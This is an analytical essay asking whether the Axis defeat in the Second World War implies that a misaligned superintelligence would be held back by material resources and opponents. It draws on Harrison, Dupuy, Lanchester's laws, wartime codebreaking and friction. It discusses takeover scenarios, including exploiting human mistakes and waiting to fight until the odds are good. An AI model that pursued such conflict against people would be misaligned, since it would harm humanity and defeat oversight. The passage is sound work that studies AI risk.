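# Does the Axis defeat show that a superintelligence would be bound by material limits and by its opponents?

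## The argument from the Axis defeat to the limits of superintelligence

Germany, Italy and Japan, the main Axis powers, fought the Second World War against a coalition that by the end of 1941 included Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and China. The Axis won most of the early campaigns. Germany overran Poland, France and a large part of the western Soviet Union, and Japan took much of eastern China and then South-East Asia. By September 1945 all three had surrendered. Each had fought its own war from its own resources and shared little with the others.

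Historians still disagree about why the Axis lost. A common answer is that it took on enemies with far more people, factories and raw materials, so skill could delay defeat but not prevent it. Some people apply this to artificial intelligence. They argue that if the Axis would have lost even with perfect coordination, then clever planning can achieve only so much against a larger and determined opponent, and a very intelligent machine would run into the same limit.

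This step matters because much of the worry about advanced AI rests on the opposite belief, that a system clever enough could get its way against all of humanity. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the position such a system might reach a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition of this as technological or other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Anyone who accepts the argument from the Axis defeat doubts that intelligence alone can give an actor that advantage.

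### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy, science and persuasion. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, uses the word as a synonym for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but many writers reserve AGI for systems that roughly match human abilities in all areas. A superintelligence is misaligned if its goals conflict with those of the people it should serve.

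A material limit is a limit on what an actor can do that comes from its output, energy, raw materials, equipment and labour. Japan's dependence on imported fuel is an example. An opponent limit is one that other actors impose when they respond by arming, forming alliances, copying a method that works, or striking first.

Material resources and opponents limit every actor, and they would limit a superintelligence too. The question is whether these limits would be binding, meaning that they would decide the outcome even if the superintelligence acted as well as it could. For example, a chess program that starts without its queen will still beat a beginner, so the missing queen is not a binding limit in that game, but it may well be one against a world champion.

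### The argument in four premises

The argument is based on a thought experiment called the Coordinated Axis, in which Germany, Italy and Japan plan and fight as a single actor but have the same resources, knowledge and enemies as they did in the war.

1. The Axis fought with more skill and surprise than its enemies, yet lost to a larger coalition that adapted.
2. Perfect coordination would not have closed the gap.
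3. Coordination is a fair stand-in for what greater intelligence adds.
4. A superintelligence would face the same kind of contest.

Therefore the same material and opponent limits would bind a superintelligence.

This wording is a reconstruction. Several writers have argued that resources and opponents would limit a very intelligent machine, and historians have long debated whether the Axis could have won, but no published text appears to connect the two through a Coordinated Axis. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the war, so historical evidence bears on them directly. Premises 3 and 4 apply the result to AI.

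### How large the Allied margin was

In *The economics of World War II*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (1998) argues that economics ultimately "determined the outcome" of the war, but that military factors mattered more at first, until the end of 1941 or some way into 1942 depending on the theatre. Surprise, speed, concentration of forces and choice of objectives all favoured the Axis in this period, and Germany and Japan inflicted crushing defeats on a richer group of powers. From 1942 the fighting became a war of attrition. The Allies could take risks, absorb mistakes and replace their losses, and military quality came to matter less than population and gross domestic product (GDP).

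Harrison's main measure is the combined GDP of the great powers on each side, grouped by their 1942 alliances. The Allies had 2.4 times the output of the Axis in 1938 and 2.0 times in 1941, their low point. The chapter's text gives a ratio of 3.3 for 1944, but Harrison later found a spreadsheet error that had overstated Soviet output, and his corrected table gives 3.1.

The same chapter gives another prewar ratio, 1.4 to 1, which is easy to confuse with the 2.4. It compares the alliances as they stood in 1938, including their empires. The Allied side includes Britain and France with their colonies, the British dominions, Poland and Czechoslovakia, but excludes the United States and the Soviet Union, which had not yet joined. The 2.4 figure leaves out the colonies and counts both countries as Allies from the start.

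| Who is on each side | Year of the output figures | Allied GDP as a multiple of Axis GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France against Germany (with Austria), Italy and Japan, no colonies | 1938 | 0.7 |
| The alliances of 1938, with their empires | 1938 | 1.4 |
| The coalitions of 1942, with all the territory each then held | 1938 | 1.3 |
| The great powers, on the sides they took by 1942 | 1938 | 2.4 |
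| The same great powers | 1941 | 2.0 |
| The same great powers | 1944 | 3.1 |

The figure of 1.3 to 1 for the territories of 1942 is close to what Axis planners had hoped for. By then the Axis had conquered lands with a prewar population of nearly 350 million. If those lands had kept producing as they did in 1938 and Allied output had not grown, the two sides would have been close to equal; without China the ratio is 1.1 to 1. But output fell in all the conquered lands, and the poor farming regions of eastern Europe yielded little. American GDP rose from $800 billion in 1938 to about $1,500 billion in 1944, at 1990 prices. Harrison points out that German and Japanese leaders had not expected their enemies to mobilise so energetically.

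So the material gap came partly from the opponents' response. It also depended on which countries joined the Allies. In 1941 Britain and the Soviet Union together had a GDP of about $700 billion, against about $910 billion for the Axis powers and occupied France. Adding the United States gave the Allies the larger economy.

The Allies' lead in weapons was wider than their lead in output. From 1942 to 1944 the Allied great powers built 2.6 times as many combat aircraft as the Axis, 3.1 times as many guns, 4.7 times as many tanks, 5.5 times as many major warships and more than 15 times as many machine pistols. By 1944 the five great powers still fighting had over 43 million people under arms, two thirds of them on the Allied side. The Allies outnumbered the Axis by almost 2 to 1 on the eastern front as well as in the west and the Pacific.

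All this supports premise 1. Harrison even thinks that German and Japanese forces could have beaten equal numbers of their opponents at any point in the war, and he describes how each side improved its tanks and fighters in response to the other's. But this skill belonged to the armies and navies. It is harder to credit the governments with it, since they chose to fight larger economies.

### Whether coordination could have closed the gap

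Nobody fought the war that premise 2 describes, so the evidence for the premise is indirect. Adam Tooze, who wrote *The Wages of Destruction*, a history of the Nazi economy, is sceptical of any route to a German victory. He thinks historians should instead explain why the Allies took so long to win and why so many millions of people died in the process. German agriculture was so backward that in the 1940s more people worked on farms than served in the armed forces. The victory over France in 1940 resulted from two improvisations, the pact with Stalin and a very risky plan of attack through Belgium. Tooze finds no worked-out strategy for beating stronger powers behind either.

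Rough arithmetic on Harrison's tables supports the same conclusion. In 1942 Germany spent about 64 per cent of its national income on the war, Japan 33 per cent and Italy 22. If a single Axis command had raised Japan and Italy to the German level, it would have added about $120 billion of war effort, again at 1990 prices, which is less than the roughly $200 billion by which American military spending grew between 1942 and 1943. Italy and Japan might not have managed the increase, because the Allied blockade kept out the fuel and materials that more war production would have needed.

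This reasoning is weakest on the eastern front, where the Soviet Union had no economic lead over Germany. Soviet GDP was about 70 per cent of Germany's in both 1942 and 1943, and by the same rough arithmetic the total Soviet war effort in 1942 came to less than $170 billion. An extra $120 billion on the Axis side, or even half of that, could have mattered a great deal if the Axis had found a way to use it there. Harrison likewise argues that Italy and Japan were so small beside Britain and America that the share of output they gave to the war made no difference, whereas in the east a Germany that gave 60 per cent of its output would have beaten a Soviet Union that gave 30.

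The historian Richard Overy has made the best-known case against explaining the Axis defeat by resources. *Victory Under Scrutiny*, the Wilson Quarterly's review of his book *Why the Allies Won*, cites the book's figures for 1943. Germany produced 340 million tons of coal and 30 million tons of steel, while the Soviet Union produced 90 million and 8 million. Yet the Soviet Union made 24,000 tanks to Germany's 17,000, about five times as many for each ton of steel. Steel was also used for other things, such as submarines, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Germany. Overy blames the way the German regime worked. Hitler thought willpower more important than economic organisation, rival agencies got in each other's way, and the air force's procurement chief insisted that even heavy bombers be able to dive-bomb.

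If that is right, better management could have got much more out of the same coal and steel, and the Coordinated Axis might have been much stronger than the real one. Tooze disagrees. He traces the idea that Germany had great untapped potential to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who insisted after the war that more rationalisation would have changed the outcome. Tooze thinks too many historians have believed this. In his view Germany, like Britain, made about as many weapons as one would expect from its prewar industry.

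The two historians differ partly because they compare Germany with different countries. Germany looks normal beside Britain but wasteful beside the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union, however, was the exception among the powers, with an economy that the state had remade by force over the previous decade. A common Axis command could hardly have done the same in the middle of a war.

Harrison also gives Overy some support, writing that Axis "military failures", rather than economic weakness, were largely why the first period ended without a decisive victory. On his account, the Axis came close to winning before resources had much chance to count. In *Why the Rich Won*, Harrison (2004) argues more strongly that economics would have played no important part if the war had gone as the aggressors planned. They planned to win in a short campaign, and Germany's plan failed at the Battle of Moscow in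 late 1941.

In 1998 Overy objected that an account like Harrison's leaves no room for moral, political, technical and organisational factors. Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, replies that countries with ample resources always found it easier to solve such problems, and that organisational or moral defects proved fatal only where resources were also short. He agrees that economic determinism makes bad history and that resources alone cannot explain the eastern front, where, judging by every precedent, the Soviet economy should have collapsed in 1942. His reply to Overy rests on a mechanism he describes in his 2004 paper. Leadership, organisation and morale may have been unequal at first, but they tended to even out as the war went on, because defeat usually made an army more determined and its commanders more inventive. Once they had evened out, the side with more material won.

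The same paper also complicates premise 2. Harrison suspects that the Allies pooled their supplies and military decisions more than the Axis did, and that the ratios of men and weapons therefore understate the Allied advantage. In Stanford News' *Axis powers miscalculated after early advantages in World War II*, which summarises his history of the war, Victor Davis Hanson also describes the Allies after June 1942 as the more united and pragmatic side, with larger populations and economies. Jeffrey Record, in a monograph for the US Army War College, attributes the defeat to a combination of causes, including resources. Some of the Allied advantage therefore came from better coordination, and a Coordinated Axis would have closed that part of the gap.

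A Coordinated Axis would still have had about half the output of its enemies. Premise 2 is therefore convincing for a long war and much less so for a short one. If the Coordinated Axis had not won by about the end of 1942, it would very probably have lost to the same coalition. Whether it could have defeated the Soviet Union before then is an open question.

### Who makes the claim about AI

The general claim that intelligence cannot make up for a large enough shortage of everything else is common in print. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued for it in 2021 in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He supposes that the machine is a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem that people work on, then changes the starting position in a series of games.

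The machine first plays chess with only its king and pawns. Hoel, who says he is out of practice, expects to beat it easily. The machine then plays StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time. It wins from an even start. But if it started 30 seconds late, great human players would probably beat it consistently, because thinking a hundred times faster does not make its workers dig or its factories build any faster. Hoel adds that resources and position matter more in more complex games, since small errors multiply and players have less of the information they need to make predictions. In the last game, Conquer the World, one agent starts alone and has to defeat every nation on Earth. Hoel compares this to a StarCraft match where the machine has a single drone and human bases cover the map. He concludes that no strategy reliably wins Conquer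 the World, and that a superintelligence would know this.

People have tested in chess how far skill can make up for missing pieces. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur rated about 1100 describes playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, with the program short of pieces. The amateur took about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win one. In the comments, a much stronger amateur reports beating Stockfish at the first attempt when it started without a rook, but describes getting crushed by LeelaQueenOdds, a program built specially to play without its queen, from positions that should have been easy wins. Another commenter gives the likely reason. Stockfish chooses its moves as if the opponent will make no mistakes, which works poorly when it is far behind, while LeelaQueenOdds chooses moves for an opponent who plays well but imperfectly. At the top level the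 handicaps are smaller. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* mentions that in November 2020 another program, Komodo, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura while two pawns down.

Hoel is right that there is some handicap no player can overcome. The chess results show that its size depends heavily on how well the stronger player exploits human error, but they cannot be used to work out the equivalent handicap in the real world. His last game also assumes an answer to premise 4, because the machine starts with nothing and everyone is already its enemy.

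Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion but distrust games as evidence altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have always gained it through their tools. They consider chess misleading because few real tasks reward fast calculation as much. In many other areas, they say, chance limits performance and trained people are already close to that limit. They make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people in two such areas: forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

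Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. The argument from the Axis is that even a large gap in ability would not be enough to overcome material limits and opponents. Evidence that AI systems far outperform people assisted by AI would therefore weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but not the argument from the Axis.

The closest published argument to this one is by the political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. He considers a state that has AGI at its disposal and argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable and no plan is safe against all of their possible replies. His main example is an Axis victory, the German attack on France in 1940. French and British generals could have cut off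 and encircled the attackers if they had understood the attack sooner and moved forces towards the Ardennes. Weisiger says an AGI might have found the best plan available, but it would still have been a gamble. He discusses limits imposed by opponents, such as the jamming and netting that each side in Ukraine has used against the other's drones. He also discusses material limits, since an army that keeps losing its best equipment can fight only as fast as industry replaces it.

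Writers who expect more from superintelligence cite other wars. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the Gulf War of 1991 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition still won decisively, which Aschenbrenner attributes to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to produce a similar lead by compressing decades of military research into a short time.

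### What a fair test needs

Each side has one war in its favor, so the dispute depends on which war is a fair test. A case is a fair test of whether a factor decides outcomes if it meets two conditions. The factor has to vary, so that one can see whether the result changes with it. The case also has to resemble the one it is applied to, here a conflict between a superintelligence and people, in whatever else decides the outcome.

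The Gulf War meets the second condition poorly. The coalition had better weapons than Iraq, but it also had much larger economies and little fear that a wider alliance would form against it. A misaligned superintelligence with few resources of its own would not be in that position.

The Axis case is limited both as a test of intelligence and in its resemblance to a superintelligence. The Coordinated Axis varies coordination while holding knowledge fixed, so it tests the power of intelligence only if coordination can stand in for intelligence. It is also hypothetical. Historians infer that it would have lost, largely from the same ratios of output and weapons that explain why the real Axis lost. The Axis powers went to war at particular dates, against enemies they had already alarmed, with economies that could grow only so fast, and they sought control mainly by conquest. Each of these circumstances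 helped decide the war, so the result applies to a superintelligence only to the extent that it would share them.

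## Whether better coordination can stand in for greater intelligence

Premise 3 relies on coordination being a fair stand-in for what greater intelligence adds. That depends on what people mean when they call one side in a war cleverer than the other. They may mean unity of purpose, with every part of that side working to one plan; fighting skill, which gets more out of the same soldiers and weapons; or discovery, which includes finding out what the enemy is doing and inventing new weapons and methods.

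The Coordinated Axis changes only unity of purpose, which the real Axis was short of. Italy invaded Greece in October 1940 without consulting Germany. Japan signed a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union in April 1941, two months before the German invasion, and did not tell Germany where or when it would attack the United States. A single command might have avoided all of this, but it would not have enabled the Axis to read more Allied messages or design better radar.

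A superintelligence would differ from people mainly in strategy and science, which are part of its definition. The definition doesn't include unity of purpose, and whether many copies of an AI would act as one is a separate question. Coordination also has a limit, because at best it combines everything the partners already have. Nobody knows of a similar limit on skill or discovery.

### How much better German soldiers fought

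Most estimates of fighting skill in the war go back to Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel who built mathematical models of battles. He explains his calculation in *Technology and the Human Factor in War* (1997). He starts with each side's troops and weapons and adjusts for factors such as terrain and defensive positions. This gives the ratio of strength one would expect if the troops on both sides were equally good. He then scores what actually happened, using the ground each side gained or held, its casualties and whether it carried out its mission. Dividing the actual ratio by the expected one gives the "combat effectiveness value", an estimate of how much more one side achieves than the other with equal numbers and equipment.

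Dupuy's example is the Battle of Antietam in the American Civil War. The Union army was much larger, and after allowing for the Confederates' defensive position, he gives the Union an expected advantage of 1.4 to 1 (0.71 from the Confederate side). He scores the actual result as 1.16 in the Confederates' favour, so they did 1.63 times as well as expected (1.16 divided by 0.71). Since Dupuy thinks the soldiers were equally good, he credits the difference to the Confederate general, Robert E. Lee.

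Dupuy finds an average German value of about 1.2 against the Western Allies in the fighting in Italy and north-west Europe between September 1943 and January 1945. He finds 2.4 for one German tank corps at the Battle of Kursk in July 1943, which means that 100 Germans were worth 240 Soviet soldiers with similar equipment.

A larger number, 50 per cent, often appears in discussions of the same research, but it refers to casualties. Lawrence (2020), in *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army*, quotes it from a 1985 newspaper article by the journalist Max Hastings. Dupuy found that German ground troops inflicted casualties on British and American troops at a rate about 50 per cent higher than they suffered them, whether they were attacking or defending and whether they won or lost. This ratio is compatible with an effectiveness value of 1.2, because Dupuy's rule of thumb is that the casualty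 ratio is roughly the square of the effectiveness value.

*Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness* (Hartley, Posen and colleagues, 1991), prepared for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, applied Dupuy's model to 28 engagements and battles of the Second World War. The average German effectiveness value was 1.23 against the Americans, 1.54 against the British and 2.85 against the Soviets. The common claim that German soldiers were 20 to 30 per cent better than those of the Western Allies fits the American figure but is too low for the British one. The samples are small, with ten engagements against the Americans and nine each against the British and the Soviets.

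These estimates caused a long quarrel. According to Lawrence, who now runs the institute that Dupuy founded, some US Army officers attacked Dupuy personally and professionally. Brown (1986) took the dispute to an academic journal in *Colonel Trevor N. Dupuy and the Mythos of Wehrmacht Superiority*.

One weakness is that the value is a remainder, so it includes anything the model leaves out or weighs wrongly, including supply, morale and luck. The expected strength also depends on choices about how to score weapons, add up the scores and adjust for the situation, as an analysis on The Dupuy Institute's website explains. Hartley and colleagues found a German value of only 0.49 against the Americans in 1918, which would make the American soldiers twice as good, but they suggest that the Germans were dispirited after their last great offensive had failed, while the Americans were fresh and eager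 to fight. They also state that no reliable empirical method exists for measuring troop quality.

The data had errors too. The Swedish researcher Niklas Zetterling checked Dupuy's battles in Italy against German archives, in an exchange that The Dupuy Institute has republished. He found that the database listed the Germans with about twice as much artillery as they had in September and October 1943. At Salerno, for example, it listed more than five extra artillery battalions in support of a single German division, when the usual number was about one or fewer. An army that did as well with fewer guns must have fought better, so correcting this error raises the German value.

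In his reply, Lawrence accepted the correction but pointed out an error in the other direction. German casualty reports left out lightly wounded men who returned to duty from their division's aid station, while British and American reports included them. He estimated that the German reports therefore missed 17 to 20 per cent of casualties. Both men also suspected that the model might overrate the advantage of defending, but they disagreed about which way this would shift the result.

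Lawrence writes in a post for The Dupuy Institute that many people found it hard to accept Dupuy's model as a valid measure, so he later compared dozens of divisional engagements without it. He still found that the Germans performed better. His method, like Dupuy's, can only compare armies that fought each other.

Historians have also questioned whether the comparison is complete. Tooze's *For the anniversary of D-Day* describes two decades of research into why the Allied armies fought as they did. They were short of infantry and determined to avoid the slaughter of the First World War. In a firefight at close range they were often worse armed, since a German infantry company could have up to 15 light machine guns and an American one had two. They therefore relied on long-range firepower, and Tooze writes that they were at their most skilful and inventive in combining artillery, naval guns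 and aircraft. Such an army may look clumsy man for man and still be using its resources sensibly.

None of these criticisms suggests that the Germans had a very large quality advantage over the Western Allies. A reasonable estimate of the advantage is 1.2 to 1.5 against the Western Allies and considerably higher against the Soviet Union.

### What quality is worth against numbers

During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much quality a smaller force needs to match a larger one. Suppose that two forces, A and B, are fighting with modern weapons, and that every soldier can fire at any soldier on the other side. Let *a* be the number of B's soldiers that one soldier of A puts out of action each hour, and let *b* be the same for B. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

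dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and adding up the losses over the whole battle gives

a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²)

where A₀ and B₀ are the numbers at the start. The two sides wipe each other out exactly when aA₀² equals bB₀². Fighting strength is therefore individual quality multiplied by the square of numbers, which is why people call this Lanchester's square law. Numbers count twice because a force that doubles in size fires twice as many shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over twice as many soldiers.

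If 1,000 soldiers face 2,000, the squares of their numbers are 1 million and 4 million, so each soldier on the smaller side has to be four times as effective for the two sides to be evenly matched.

Lanchester also had a linear law for battles in which soldiers fight one on one, as with swords, or fire blindly into an area they know the enemy occupies. Extra soldiers in a sword fight have to wait their turn. A larger force under blind fire offers more targets, so the enemy hits more of its soldiers. In both cases, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by its numbers.

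| Odds against the smaller side | Quality it needs under the square law | Quality it needs under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12 to 1 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 1.22 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 2 to 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.1 to 1 | 9.6 | 3.1 |

Quality in these equations means the rate at which one soldier inflicts casualties, so the German figure against the Western Allies is 1.5. Under the square law, that rate offsets odds of about 1.22 to 1, which is close to Dupuy's effectiveness value. By 1944 the Allies outnumbered the Axis by nearly 2 to 1, and their output was 3.1 times as large. The German quality advantage in the west was much too small to offset these advantages.

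In the east, German fighting effectiveness came closer to making up for smaller numbers. In the tank corps that Dupuy studied at Kursk, 100 Germans inflicted 5.15 casualties a day and 100 Soviet soldiers inflicted 1.11, a ratio of 4.6. Under the square law, that advantage would offset being outnumbered by more than 2 to 1. Dupuy attributes the German defeat to Soviet numbers. The Soviet commanders also had a whole army group in reserve, while the Germans had nothing comparable.

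The same equations give a rough estimate of how much coordination adds to strength. Under the square law, three equal forces that fight the enemy one after another have a combined strength of three times the square of one force's numbers. If they fight together, their strength is nine times that square, so perfect coordination triples it. Under the linear law, coordination adds nothing. The Axis partners were unequal, and Germany and Japan were too far apart to combine their forces, so they would have gained less.

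A clever commander can use this effect against the enemy. A force outnumbered 2 to 1 needs four times the enemy's quality if the whole enemy army fights at once, but only twice the quality if it can fight the two halves separately. Germany did something similar when it attacked its neighbours in turn between 1939 and 1941. A commander who keeps finding such opportunities may achieve far more than the soldiers' skill alone would allow.

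Both laws describe real battles poorly. They assume that each soldier's effectiveness stays constant and that both sides fight until one has nobody left, whereas armies usually retreat or surrender long before that. The linear law fits data from Kursk better than the square law does, and the equations fit much better if one counts only the forces in action. Results also vary too widely between battles for any single formula based on troop numbers to fit them. To test a different rule, the Dupuy Institute collected figures on 98 divisional engagements in which the attacker was about three times as strong as the defender. If the two sides were equal in quality, the attacker should lose a third as many soldiers as the defender under the square law and the same number under the linear law. The attacker lost less than half as many as the defender in 44 of these engagements, the losses were within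 a factor of two of each other in 30, and the attacker lost more than twice as many in 24.

The equations' most important weakness for the comparison with a superintelligence is that they leave out discovery. They treat quality as a fixed number, but a new weapon or a broken code can change it in the middle of a war. If one side finds a way of fighting that the other cannot counter, the other side's effectiveness falls towards zero. The quality ratio then has no upper limit, and even a very large advantage in numbers may not help.

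### Which side knew more

In the Second World War the Allies were generally better at discovering the enemy's secrets. Polish mathematicians first broke the German Enigma cipher in the 1930s, and during the war British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a large share of the German military messages encrypted with it. American codebreakers read Japan's main diplomatic cipher and parts of its naval code. In the spring of 1942 they worked out that Japan was about to attack Midway, a small American base in the Pacific. The US Navy had three aircraft carriers waiting for Japan's four, and sank all four while losing one of its own. The better-informed side won with fewer carriers, though luck played a large part.

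The Axis governments were often badly informed about their enemies. In August 1941 Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff, wrote in his diary that the army had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. The British controlled Germany's spies in Britain and used them to send false reports, which helped persuade the German command that the Normandy landings of 1944 were a diversion and that the main invasion would come near Calais.

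Germany had good radar when the war began, but Britain had gone further in linking radar stations, observers and fighter squadrons into one system of air defence. In early 1940 physicists at the University of Birmingham built a much better cavity magnetron, a device that produces powerful short-wavelength radio signals. It made accurate radar small enough to fit in aircraft, and Britain shared it with the United States later that year.

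The atomic bomb is an even clearer case. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, so Germany had an early start. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists of Jewish descent who had settled in Britain after the Nazis took power, made the calculation that convinced the British government a bomb was feasible. Germany never expanded its project to an industrial scale, while the United States did and tested a bomb in July 1945.

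The Allies were larger than the Axis, better informed, and ahead in most of the science that mattered, so the war is not a case of a more intelligent side losing to a larger one. Germany did develop the first long-range ballistic missile, jet fighters and nerve agents, and its naval codebreakers read British convoy messages for long periods, but it would be hard to argue that the Axis as a whole knew more than its enemies.

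This also complicates the claim that resources decided the war. When Harrison writes that economics determined the outcome, he includes scientific knowledge and technological know-how among the resources. Someone who applies his conclusion to AI may be treating as material resources some of the things that a superintelligence would be good at producing.

A defender of premise 3 can reply that the Allies knew more because they were richer. The American bomb project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom built or ran plants rather than doing research. A German physicist with a perfect design would still have needed uranium and factories. This is a good reason to expect that material limits would delay many of a superintelligence's inventions too.

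Some discoveries need far fewer resources than the atomic bomb did. The Polish team that first broke Enigma was tiny, and it relied mainly on mathematics and some documents that French intelligence had bought from a German official. How tightly material limits would bind a superintelligence depends partly on how many useful discoveries need as little as breaking Enigma did, and how many need as much as the bomb. The Axis case cannot settle this, because no Axis power had both much better knowledge and much smaller resources than its opponents.

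### Larger gaps in skill and technology

Other wars come closer to the contest that premise 3 requires. In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain landed about 6,400 troops against slightly more than 13,000 Argentine troops, who surrendered 27 days later. Dupuy estimates that the British had a quality advantage of 2.5 to 4, although he warns that reliable data are hard to get and that he had not analysed the war in detail. He attributes the advantage to training and determination, since he sees no British advantage in technology. In the Six-Day War of 1967, Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria with about 200,000 troops against 328,000, helped greatly by a surprise attack that nearly wiped out the Egyptian air force.

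So quality can beat numbers when the gap is large enough, even between human armies. But these estimates cannot be used to predict other wars, because Dupuy works them out from the results. Saying that Britain won because its value was 2.5 or more would be circular, since the main evidence for that value is that Britain won.

The Gulf War of 1991 had the most one-sided result of all. About 240 of the coalition's nearly 800,000 troops were killed in action, or fewer than one in 3,000. Leopold Aschenbrenner attributes this to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Dupuy disagrees. He calls the air campaign the most important single contribution to the victory, but he thinks American ground forces were so much better trained that they would have overwhelmed the Iraqis without it, though it would have taken them more than four days and they would have suffered more than 285 casualties.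 He quotes the Israeli general Rafael Eytan, who said of his army's victory over Syria in 1982 that the result would have been the same if the two sides had exchanged weapons.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle, in his 1996 article *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that both explanations are needed. He attributes the coalition's low losses to advanced weapons that let it punish Iraqi mistakes with unusual severity. Iraqi units had put many tanks behind piles of loose sand, which gave little protection and made the tanks easier to spot, and they often failed to post lookouts far enough forward to give warning. Biddle thinks that a more skilful army facing the same weapons would have inflicted much heavier losses.

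If Biddle is right, a quality advantage grows with both the number of mistakes the weaker side makes and the stronger side's ability to exploit them. A superintelligence's advantage would then depend a good deal on how careful people were. That is encouraging in one way, because people can learn to be more careful. But a system far better than people at strategy would probably notice mistakes that no human opponent would have found, and people cannot easily guard against a mistake they do not recognise as one.

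The chess results fit the same pattern, since LeelaQueenOdds probably owes its success without a queen to human mistakes. But chess tests only fighting skill. A game with missing pieces understates what a superintelligence could do, because players cannot invent new pieces or persuade enemy pieces to change sides. The game also overstates a superintelligence's power, because both players can see the whole board and every move does exactly what the player intended, which is rarely true in war.

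### How far chance and hidden information limit intelligence

The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used "friction" to mean everything that makes action in war slower and less effective than planners expect. If friction is severe enough, a brilliant plan may do hardly better than an ordinary one. Extra intelligence would then bring diminishing returns, and a very large gap in ability might matter little more than the modest one between the armies of the Second World War.

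Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, argues that friction is a permanent feature of war. In the 1990s some American officers expected new sensors and computers to let commanders see everything on a battlefield. Watts, a retired air force officer who had led part of the official study of air power in the Gulf War, thinks this unlikely. People, armies and states all adapt to one another, so a theory of war can at most predict general patterns, and seldom a particular outcome. He finds that even in the 1991 war the winning side suffered about as much friction as the Germans did in conquering France and the Low Countries in May 1940.

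That comparison supports Watts's claim that friction persists, but it is much weaker evidence that friction limits the better side's advantage. The Germans in 1940 and the coalition in 1991 both won quickly and decisively despite it. The outcome seems to depend on whether one side suffers less from friction, or copes with it better, than the other. Watts suggests that an advantage in friction works like an advantage in technology, by giving one side more options or leaving its opponent with fewer. He also cautions that America's opponents in 1991 and in the wars of the early 2000s were weak compared with the German army of the Second World War.

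Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, applies the idea to machines. He lists the sources of friction as danger, exertion, uncertainty and chance. A superintelligent machine would not tire and could adjust to events at once, so he expects it to suffer no friction compared with people. He accepts that even such a machine could not have perfect knowledge, because small errors in its picture of the world can grow into large ones. This is speculation about a system that nobody has built, and it probably goes too far. A machine that directs human soldiers or relies on equipment would still suffer friction when the soldiers tire or the equipment breaks down. But Compagnoni is right that danger and exertion affect people more than they would affect software.

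Uncertainty and chance are harder to escape. In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that these matter more the further ahead one plans. The effects of a decision become harder to predict over time, so additional intelligence helps less with a ten-year strategy than with a week-long task that has a clear result. They expect AI systems to be extremely good at such short tasks. Human leaders who could use these systems would then be at little disadvantage against an AI that made its own long-term plans. Weisiger gives a similar reason for arguing that even a perfect intelligence would often lose wars.

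Both arguments are strongest for a single large gamble, such as the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940. They are weaker where an actor can use a small advantage repeatedly. Because poker involves luck and hidden cards, a good player can easily lose to a bad one over an evening. In January 2017, the program Libratus decisively beat four professional players over 120,000 hands. Chance made each hand uncertain but did not cancel the program's advantage over the whole match. War offers fewer repetitions than poker, but some parts of it, such as reading the enemy's messages, happen every day.

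Discovery also suffers less from uncertainty than grand strategy does. Codebreakers usually know soon whether a method works, because the message either becomes readable or remains gibberish. Engineers can test a radar set before anyone relies on it in battle. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at tasks like these, so their argument implies a much tighter limit on what a superintelligence could gain from long-term planning than on what it could gain from science.

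A discovery may still fail to change the outcome of a war. In May 1941 British codebreakers gave the commander on Crete detailed warning of a German airborne invasion, but he still lost the island. Dupuy notes that the United States lost the Vietnam War despite having superior technology and arguably winning every battle. He attributes the defeat to the quality of American political leadership and the determination of the North Vietnamese. Watts regards the difficulty of turning military success into a political result as a form of friction too, and in 2004 he already doubted that the United States would get what it wanted from its invasion of Iraq.

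Chance is therefore most dangerous to an actor that has to stake everything on a single campaign and cannot freely choose when to fight it. Germany and Japan were close to that position in 1941, when both believed waiting would only make their enemies stronger.

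## Choosing when to fight

By 1941 Germany and Japan expected to weaken, which gave them a reason to fight soon. A side that expects to grow stronger can usually gain by waiting. A superintelligence that was growing stronger could put off any conflict until the odds were good, and it would then face a different kind of contest from the Axis, contrary to premise 4.

### Why a weakening side fights early

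The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard explanation in 1995, in what scholars call the bargaining model of war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, explains the model and applies it to AI. Two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a share *d* of the prize. On average, each side can expect this much from fighting:

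A: p(1 − d)

B: (1 − p)(1 − d)

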